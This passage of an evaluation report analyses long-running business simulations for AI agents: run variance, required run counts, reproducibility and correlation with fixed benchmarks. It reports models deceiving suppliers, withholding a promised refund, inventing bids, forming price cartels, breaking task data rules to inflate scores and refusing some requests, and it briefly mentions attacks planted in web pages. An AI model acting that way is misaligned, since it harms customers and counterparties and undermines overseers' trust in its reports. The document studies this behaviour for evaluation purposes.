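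Petersson proposes copying a real deployment at a chosen moment and continuing the copy as a simulation. The agent keeps its real history, so it has less reason to suspect a test, and researchers can repeat the next step as often as they like. Andon Labs tried this with an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. These results make it unlikely that the original incident was a fluke. However, a model that refused all 25 times could still have a true rate of playing the song as high as 11%, and all the trials repeat the same moment in one station's history.

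### Which simulated findings carry over

Simulations match real deployments best in the kinds of failure they produce. In both settings, models have acted on false beliefs, escalated while waiting for a reply, given up early and been misled by other agents. The evidence doesn't show whether these failures are equally common in both settings, and the same model has seldom been tested in both.

Simulated earnings don't carry over to real trading, at least for new businesses. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over a simulated year in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, while its successor sold nothing in 77 hours of real trading. Apart from the difference in length, a likely reason is that simulated customers turn up by themselves. In Vending-Bench, a formula determines how much a stocked machine sells, and in CEO-Bench, advertising brings in prospects. In the real trials, finding customers was the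 hardest part. The office vending machines support this explanation. They had customers in the building from the first day, and the hosts of the Latent Space interview describe Anthropic's as profitable by 2026.

The evidence on how models treat people is mixed. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and deliberately didn't pay it. In the real shop, the agents gave away far too much. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the shop used older models and a milder prompt. Sonnet 4.5, which worked in the shop's second phase, also refused to fix prices in the Arena. Qwen's invoices show that a model strongly instructed to make money can mistreat real strangers as well as simulated ones. But nobody has tested whether models would form price cartels in a real market. The office machines had no rival models to collude with, and the fifteen businesses in Make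 Me a Million-Bench mostly sold different things.

Whether simulations rank models correctly is also untested. Make Me a Million-Bench compared only three models, which can be ranked in only six ways. Even with Vending-Bench 2 scores for all three, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With five models, they would match by chance one time in 120, provided each model had enough runs to establish its place.

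## How many runs a comparison needs, and what can be reproduced

Most of the comparisons described so far use between one and six runs of each model. Whether that is enough depends on how much runs with the same setup differ. The best measurements of this variation come from shorter tasks, which are practical to repeat dozens of times.

### What repeated runs show

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to fix. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations through the whole set ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that tests a new model once and reports a 2-point gain may therefore have measured only luck. Setting the temperature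 to 0, which should make the model always choose the likeliest next token, didn't help. Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness.

Each of these scores is an average over 500 problems, so it varies much less than the result on a single problem. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. The typical standard deviation of a 500-problem score was 1.5 points. If the random variation is independent across problems, the standard deviation on a single problem is about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points. A long-running simulation often ends in a single result, so it is more like one problem than an average over 500.

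Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task many more times, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of harness and model. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and has to improve it. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the winner were picked at random.

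Long simulations have the same problem. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies, most of them run by different language models, in one market for 500 simulated days. It ran the same set of line-ups three times with the same seed. The table shows some of the average profits, in thousands of dollars, with each model's rank out of nine.

| Model | First time | Second time | Third time |
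|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 (1st) | 55 (1st) | 105 (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 (2nd) | 17 (3rd) | 67 (2nd) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | −20 (3rd) | 26 (2nd) | −52 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −106 (5th) | −79 (5th) | −149 (7th) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −153 (7th) | −97 (6th) | −136 (5th) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −318 (8th) | −176 (8th) | −195 (8th) |

Astra came first all three times, but its lead over Sol was $4,000 once and $38,000 twice. Qwen made a profit once and a loss twice. Each figure is an average over eight markets, so results from single markets would vary more. Some of the variation may not be chance, because the repeats handled unfinished decisions differently and removed a limit on how much text Astra and Sol could write in each decision period.

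### How a small early difference spreads

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, to fix the same problem in the web software Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model planned to search for a piece of code in the first attempt and to check the source code in the second. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the problem.

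Pairs of attempts usually diverge early. In one harness, half of DeepSWE-preview's pairs had diverged by about the fifth token at its normal temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 only delayed that point to about the 56th token.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences, but didn't test this. Some arithmetic suggests that the effect depends on the environment. If one company grows by 1.1% a day and another by 1%, the first will be 5% larger after 50 days and 64% larger after 500. A longer run therefore magnifies an early advantage in a business where growth compounds. But if a shop's daily profits vary independently around a steady average, good and bad days cancel out, and its total profit varies less in percentage terms over 500 days than over 50. This difference may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied so much more in CEO-Bench than in MerchantBench.

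The way a simulation handles memory could increase or reduce the variation between runs. The harnesses in Bjarnason and colleagues' study kept the whole history in context, while many long simulations regularly clear it and leave the model with only its notes. Clearing the history might remove an early mistake, or the model might copy the mistake into its notes and keep relying on it.

### A formula for the number of runs

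Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation and δ the difference between two models that a team wants to be able to detect. With n runs of each model, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

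n ≈ 16σ²/δ² runs of each model

With the typical spread of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference takes 16 × 1.5² / 2² = 9 runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Using the same formula, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling two of their harnesses apart on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each, and that detecting the benefit of a larger model would take about 21.

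If the standard deviation of a simulation's results equals the difference sought, σ/δ is 1 and the formula gives 16 runs of each model. For example, two models' average balances might differ by $3 million, with a standard deviation of $3 million for each model. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues paid $265 in usage fees for Claude Fable 5's best run and $153 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. At those prices, 16 runs of each would cost about $6,700. Detecting a difference half as large would take 64 runs of each and cost about $26,800.

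The next table does the same for other models, using the FutureSim prices from Goel and colleagues and the Vending-Bench 2 price from Andon Labs.

| Model and simulation | One run | 16 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Vending-Bench 2 | $810 | $13,000 | $51,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CEO-Bench | $348 | $5,600 | $22,300 |
| Claude Fable 5, CEO-Bench | $265 | $4,200 | $17,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CEO-Bench | $153 | $2,500 | $9,800 |
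| Qwen3.6 Plus, FutureSim | $150 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, FutureSim | $50 | $800 | $3,200 |

The CEO-Bench totals are probably too high, because they assume every run lasts as long as the best one, while runs end early when the company goes bankrupt. The FutureSim prices leave out grading, which costs under $50 a run. Running the models on the same several seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, as the CEO-Bench example of shared random numbers showed.

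The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when samples are small, so it's safer to add a run or two. With five runs of each model, a team can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. With three runs, the difference has to be at least about three standard deviations.

A harder problem is that nobody knows σ in advance. If a team estimates it from three trial runs, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, at 95% confidence. Because n depends on σ², the team could plan four times as many runs as it needs, or only a fortieth as many. Ten trial runs narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. For δ, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend using the smallest difference that would change a decision, and warn that the largest gap in a set of finished runs is a flattering choice.

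Someone who only wants one good result needs far fewer runs. In the flight task, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model (0.0091). But this works only when the user can discard the bad attempts, which the owner of a real shop can't do.

### Bankruptcies and extreme results

An average is a poor summary when some companies fail and others grow rich. Leaving out the failed runs makes it worse, because a model that takes big risks and usually fails would then be judged only on its successful runs. Each failure should count, and it helps to report the failure rate separately from the results of the other runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report failures separately for their larger model, which produced an acceptable program in 144 of 156 runs, compared with 150 of 156 for the smaller one. That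 difference could be due to chance.

A *survival curve* shows the share of runs still active each day. Chen and colleagues publish the average number of days each model's companies survived, and for three of the models we can use this to calculate when the failures happened. Opus 4.8's one bankrupt company lasted 134 days, Fable 5's lasted 385, and Sol's two lasted about 191 days each.

| Companies still operating | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
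|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Day 150 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Day 250 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Day 400 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Day 500 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each lost one of their three companies. Fable 5's failed company lasted almost three times as long as Opus 4.8's, but with only three runs each, the difference may be luck. The average number of days survived is less informative than the curve because the simulation stops at day 500, so a company about to fail then counts the same as one that could go on for years.

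The published spreads around those averages are also smaller than the standard sample formula would give. Chen and colleagues' figures match a calculation that divides by three, the number of runs, but the standard formula divides by two. For Fable 5, dividing by three gives a standard deviation of 54 days, and dividing by two gives 66.

The median, or middle result, doesn't change if the best run makes $10 million or $100 million. It also comes with a simple confidence interval that works for results of any shape. The true median lies between the lowest and highest of n runs with a probability of at least

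1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ

The chance that the range from the lowest to the highest result contains the true median is 75% for three runs, 94% for five and 97% for six. Using this range as a 95% interval for the median therefore requires at least six runs. With fewer, it is better to plot every run.

With more runs, researchers can use the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. If there are 20 runs, a computer draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used 20,000 resamples. The computer has to draw whole runs, not single days or messages, or whole games in a shared world. *CEO Arena*'s main results cover 216 companies, but these come from 27 markets and only three seeds.

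The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. For Sol's three CEO-Bench runs, it gives an interval from zero to $11.3 million, which is just the range of the results. Kimi K2.6 had no bankruptcies in its three runs, so the bootstrap would never produce one, although the model's true bankruptcy rate could be as high as 63%.

Extremely good results need checking as well. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on a file meant only for testing. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a ranking by best run would have rewarded rule-breaking. Removing them barely changed the differences between the pairings' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka searched every program for violations and published the reason for each verdict.

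Some failures come from the harness or the service. In *CEO Arena*, if a model doesn't finalise its decisions within the limits on replies, text and time, it loses them and its old policies continue. This happened to Claude Sonnet 5 in 24% of its decision periods in the main experiment, but never to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Sonnet's low rank may partly reflect trouble with the limits rather than poor business sense. Yan and colleagues keep these runs in the results and publish the number of unfinished decisions for every model.

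### Re-reading the log

When people call a simulation reproducible, they can mean any of three things: that others can recompute its results from the stored log, replay the environment with the recorded actions, or run the model again and get similar results.

Re-reading a log is the easiest check, and it catches counting errors. It could show which of the three published crime totals for Emergence World's mixed town is correct. It can't show how a model usually behaves if the team has published only one representative run. It also depends on the simulator having applied its rules correctly.

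### Replaying the environment

A replay tests the simulator. If the software has stored the actions and can reproduce the chance events, it can recompute every state without calling a language model. Yan and colleagues replayed all 53 of their runs, a total of 26,500 simulated days, and got the same final states and scores. They say this confirms that the recorded decisions lead to the recorded results, but not that the models would make the same decisions again.

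Replaying an agent's recorded actions can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If a researcher changes a price on day 10, the recorded actions from day 11 onwards are still responses to the old price. In Vending-Bench, where a language model writes the suppliers' emails, an exact replay would also require storing those emails.

A simulator also has to control time. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents copy temporary links and passwords exactly and use them before they expire. In one example, an agent has to download three files whose links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last starts that download at 16 seconds, after the link has expired. On a real clock, a slow connection could cause the same failure even if the agent chose the right order. ContractBench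 therefore uses a *virtual clock*, which advances only according to the simulation's rules.

Each attempt also gets a *trace hash*, a short code calculated from its record. Records that differ by even one character will almost certainly have different hashes, so researchers can check whether two attempts were identical without comparing the full logs. The hash doesn't show where two attempts diverged or which was better.

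Wang and colleagues ran most combinations of model and task three times, at temperature 0. In 86.6% of the 733 combinations they analysed, every run had the same outcome. They attribute the differences in the rest to the agents' choices under time pressure, since the clock and the seeds hold the environment fixed. But agreement across three runs is weak evidence that a model is consistent. A model that passes a task 95% of the time would get three matching results in 86% of cases. A model that always fails would also count as perfectly consistent.

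Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual clock makes the test less realistic. A model that thinks for a long time might miss a real deadline but meet a virtual one. *CEO Arena* has simulated days but also limits each decision period to 60 minutes of real computing time, so a slow service can affect the outcome. Timeouts were rare, with 54 in almost 30,000 decision periods.

### Running the model again

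Even if the environment repeats exactly, the model's output may differ. One cause is sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens. A seed can make those choices repeatable if the provider allows it, but a seed doesn't prevent numerical differences on the server, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Those differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models add up many numbers, and a server may change the order depending on how many requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the run may then follow a different path.

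Other users' requests can affect some models more directly. *DiFR* (2025) describes models made of specialised parts, called experts, in which the expert that handles a token can depend on what else the server is processing. More precise arithmetic reduces rounding errors, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it can't guarantee identical results.

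Engineers can remove much of this variation if they control the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order of addition fixed regardless of how many requests arrive together. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then gave identical output 1,000 times. The first version of the software added about 61.5% overhead, which another team later cut to about 34%. This works only if the hardware and software stay the same, which a customer of a commercial service can't ensure.

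Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified exact model names, but the services didn't record which build answered each request. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Wang and colleagues store the model's identifier with every result, so a later team can at least check that it is requesting the same one. None of this helps once a company retires a model, because nobody outside the company can run it again. Models with downloadable weights can still be run as long as somebody keeps a copy.

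For most commercial models, a second team should expect similar overall results but not the same sequence of actions. Checking whether the results are similar takes several runs. If two teams each average three runs of the same unchanged model, their averages will differ by more than 1.6 standard deviations about one time in twenty. With so few runs, a sound result can seem not to replicate, or a real change in the model can go unnoticed.

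### What a report should state

Yan and colleagues' records are a useful example. A single file lists the seeds, line-ups, prompt, tools, limits and provider settings, and hashes link the results to the exact code. A report on a long-running simulation should state:

- how many complete runs each model had, with which seeds, and the result of every run
- how the team chose that number, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect
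- whether each ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval
- how the scores treat bankruptcies, timeouts and rule-breaking, and which runs the team excluded
- the exact model identifier, provider, settings and dates
- the versions of the simulator and harness, including the prompt and memory rules
- where to find the full logs, and whether they replay to the same final state
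- the cost of a run

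## Whether long simulations rank models differently from fixed tests

A single run of a long simulation can cost hundreds of dollars, so it matters whether a cheaper test would rank the models the same way. If ordinary benchmark scores predict the ranking, the simulation adds realism and a detailed log, but little new information about which model is better. If they don't, either the simulation measures something the benchmarks don't, or its ranking is mostly noise.

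### CEO-Bench against a broad index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Most of the benchmarks are fixed tests, but a few are long tasks, such as a factory-building game. All 16 models in the July version of CEO-Bench have an index score.

| Model | Index score | Index rank | CEO-Bench rank |
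|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155.9 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 153.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | 9 | 11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 10 | 16 |
| GLM 5.2 | 152.0 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 | 12 | 15 |
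| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 13 | 10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 150.9 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 16 | 8 |

The CEO-Bench ranks use the cash in each model's best run, and the longest run for the four models that always went bankrupt. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

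ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences sum to 232, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 1,392/4,080 = 0.66. With only 16 models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9.

For comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of fixed benchmarks, or 0.68 when the two tested different kinds of skill. CEO-Bench's ranking therefore matches the index's about as closely as one fixed benchmark's ranking matches another's. Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend on which models are included, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The models tested on CEO-Bench were released within nine months of each other, which makes a high correlation less likely.

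### How much of the mismatch is noise

The order of places 5 to 12 in CEO-Bench means little. Those eight models started with $1 million, and their best runs ended with between $33,260 and $75,126. Reordering them could move the correlation anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86, and a random order would give 0.65 on average, almost exactly the observed figure.

GPT-5.5 has the largest mismatch between its simulation rank and its index rank. Chen and colleagues report that its company held $6.58 million partway through the run that finished with $33,260. If the company had kept that money, GPT-5.5 would have ranked third, as it does on the index, and the correlation would have been 0.81. One run of one model can therefore change the correlation considerably.

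The index is noisy too. Half of the models lie within 3.6 points of each other, which is less than the 4.8-point width of Grok 4.20's 90% interval.

So chance could explain most of the disagreement about best-run cash, but it can't so easily explain the disagreement about survival. The correlation between the index and the average number of days a model's companies lasted is only 0.41, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.8. Based on the published spreads, run-to-run variation accounts for about a fifth of the variance in those averages. If the index predicted true survival perfectly, that much noise would still leave a correlation of a little under 0.9, which is above the whole interval.

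Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 have index scores too close to separate, but Grok's companies never lasted beyond day 59, while Kimi's always reached day 500. Kimi, Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the only models that never went bankrupt, and none of them made a profit. The index may be better at predicting how much a model can earn when things go well than whether it will avoid bankruptcy.

### Vending-Bench 2 agrees less well

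Andon Labs' September top ten for Vending-Bench 2 includes seven models that also appear in Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Index score | Index rank | Average balance | Vending-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 1 | $11,182 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 2 | $9,619 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 3 | $7,343 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 4 | $7,524 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 5 | $10,937 | 2 |
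| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6 | $8,018 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 | $8,314 | 4 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.29, with an interval from about −0.6 to 0.85, so seven models are too few to show much. GPT-6 Astra leads the top ten, and if it also ranked first on the index, the correlation would rise to 0.52. Using only the top of the leaderboard also lowers the correlation. The list has more than 50 other models, many of them probably weak on both measures, and including them would bring the two rankings closer.

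If long simulations measured a shared ability that fixed tests miss, CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 should rank models similarly. Four of the models in CEO-Bench are in Andon Labs' top ten for Vending-Bench 2, and two others, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, scored too low to be included. Across these six, the rank correlation between the simulations is about −0.26. Six models are far too few to establish that the simulations disagree, but these results show no sign of a common "long-running" skill. Chen and colleagues note that Vending-Bench lets a model build up its gains fairly steadily, while their CEO-Bench requires large investments that pay back much later.

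### One general ability or several

Most published analyses of benchmark scores cover fixed tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models as if they were people taking a set of intelligence tests. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component, general ability, captured about half of the variance. The second was only borderline significant, and it was highest for models that were good at agentic tasks and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

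The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found a single factor and another found three, and it attributes the conflict partly to changes in which AI systems were tested.

A general preference for agentic work doesn't explain how Claude models rank in simulated businesses. They don't consistently beat their index rank, although the second component might seem to predict that they would. In CEO-Bench, Haiku 4.5 finished eight places above its index rank, but the other five Claude models finished within two places of theirs. In Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 beat their index rank, while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did badly.

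Epoch AI also asks why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may rise together only because developers work on all of them. In the second case, a model could get better overall but worse at running a shop if its developer stopped training it for shopkeeping, and something close to this happened in May 2026.

### Why Opus 4.8 fell behind Opus 4.7

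Opus 4.8 clearly outperformed Opus 4.7 on fixed tests, but its results in long simulations were mixed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 4.1 points higher on its own index, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports better performance on nearly all evaluations. It also did better in CEO-Bench, where its best run turned the starting $1 million into $2.4 million, while Opus 4.7's best run ended with $70,620. Each model went bankrupt in one of its three runs. But Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2.

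*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists the causes that Andon Labs found in the logs. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

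Part of the problem was the effort setting. At "Max" effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. This filled its context sooner, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result. At "High" effort, Opus 4.8 did much better, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

Anthropic had another explanation. It had trained Opus 4.8 without a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, because it found that this part had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Its report also describes Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, for instance against instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file.

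Together, these explanations suggest why CEO-Bench gave the opposite result. Its large customers negotiate by formula, and it has no fraudulent wholesalers. Its harness clears the history every simulated week however much a model writes, so long reasoning should do less damage to memory. The model had the same weaknesses in both simulations, but they hurt its results only in Vending-Bench 2. Luck may also have helped, since the CEO-Bench comparison uses the best of three runs.

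Fable 5 is a second exception. It came first in CEO-Bench, but according to NeuronFeed, it made less money than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every level of effort. Some of Fable 5's scores also include work by another model. In the June version of CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues note that Fable 5 refused some requests, which then went to Opus 4.8, and that one run stopped because of a refusal. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise lists its score for Fable 5 as including answers from Opus 4.8. On a fixed test, a substitute affects only the questions it answers, but in a simulation its decisions also affect the situation the first model faces afterwards.

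### An honest model in the audit, a dishonest one in the Arena

Fixed tests and simulations can also seem to disagree about conduct. In Anthropic's July 2026 audit, published only days before the Arena results, Opus 5 was the least deceptive of the company's recent models. Besides the broken agreements, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the model inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

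An automated audit puts a model through many separate scenarios with different instructions, and a grader scores each transcript. The Arena repeats one scenario with one instruction, to make more money than the other models. Its score also directly rewards some kinds of dishonesty, because the money saved by not paying a refund or by getting a discount with a false quote stays in the model's bank balance. Many audit scenarios offer no comparable reward for lying.

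A model can look less honest in a long simulation than in a short audit even if it lies at the same rate in both. Suppose it lies in 1% of the situations where a lie might help. An audit with one such situation per scenario would show a rate of 1%, which looks low. A simulated year with 300 such situations would contain three lies on average, and 95% of runs would contain at least one. A journalist who read the log of one of those runs could truthfully report that the model lied to its suppliers.

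Raw counts can also exaggerate differences between models. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and that more than twice as large a share of its emails concerned coordination. A raw count of coordination emails would show a gap of more than twelve times, mostly because Fable 5 sent more emails overall.

A long simulation and an audit may classify the same act differently. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8 had a category for misleading users. That category may not cover a model that lies to a supplier in a simulation, because the supplier isn't a user and the lie may serve the user's wishes.

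Both results for Opus 5 can therefore be right. The audit shows that it was less deceptive than earlier Claude models across a broad mix of situations, and the Arena shows that it would still deceive when a strong instruction to win made deceit profitable. The second finding is more relevant to somebody who wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers. Researchers could check how much the prompt matters by using the Arena's instruction in the audit and having the same grader score both sets of transcripts.

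The two methods sometimes agree. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and was much more honest in agentic work. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier models and did less price-fixing. Fable 5 followed in June, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations.

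### What fixed tests still do better

To explain Opus 4.8's low balance, Andon Labs had to search long logs for scams, weak bargaining and lost memory, then rerun the simulation at another setting. A fixed test can isolate one of these problems. For example, a test with 500 supplier emails, half of them from fraudsters, would measure how easily a model falls for scams, unaffected by its pricing or notes. But someone has to suspect a weakness before writing a test for it, and a simulation is a good way to discover one.

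Fixed tests are also far more precise for the money. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $1.78 for Opus 4.8, while the model's best CEO-Bench run cost $348. Three such runs cost as much as about 590 tasks. If the tasks were independent and the model passed half of them, the 95% margin would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. With three runs of a simulation, the 95% margin for the mean is plus or minus 2.48 standard deviations.

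Fixed tests are also easier to repeat. A researcher who doubts one answer can ask the question again from the same starting point for a couple of dollars. Checking one decision from the middle of a simulation is harder because, without a saved copy of the state, a new run may never reach the same situation.

However, fixed tests become less useful over time. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and once most models score near 100%, a test can no longer separate them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for this reason, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. A simulation scored by bank balance has no maximum score, though CEO-Bench has a minimum of zero, where four models tie.

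The same update added simulated office projects that represent several weeks of work, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. As broad indexes include more such projects, their rankings may become more similar to those from long simulations. A higher correlation would then partly reflect the change in what the indexes test, and wouldn't show that short questions had become better at predicting long-run performance.
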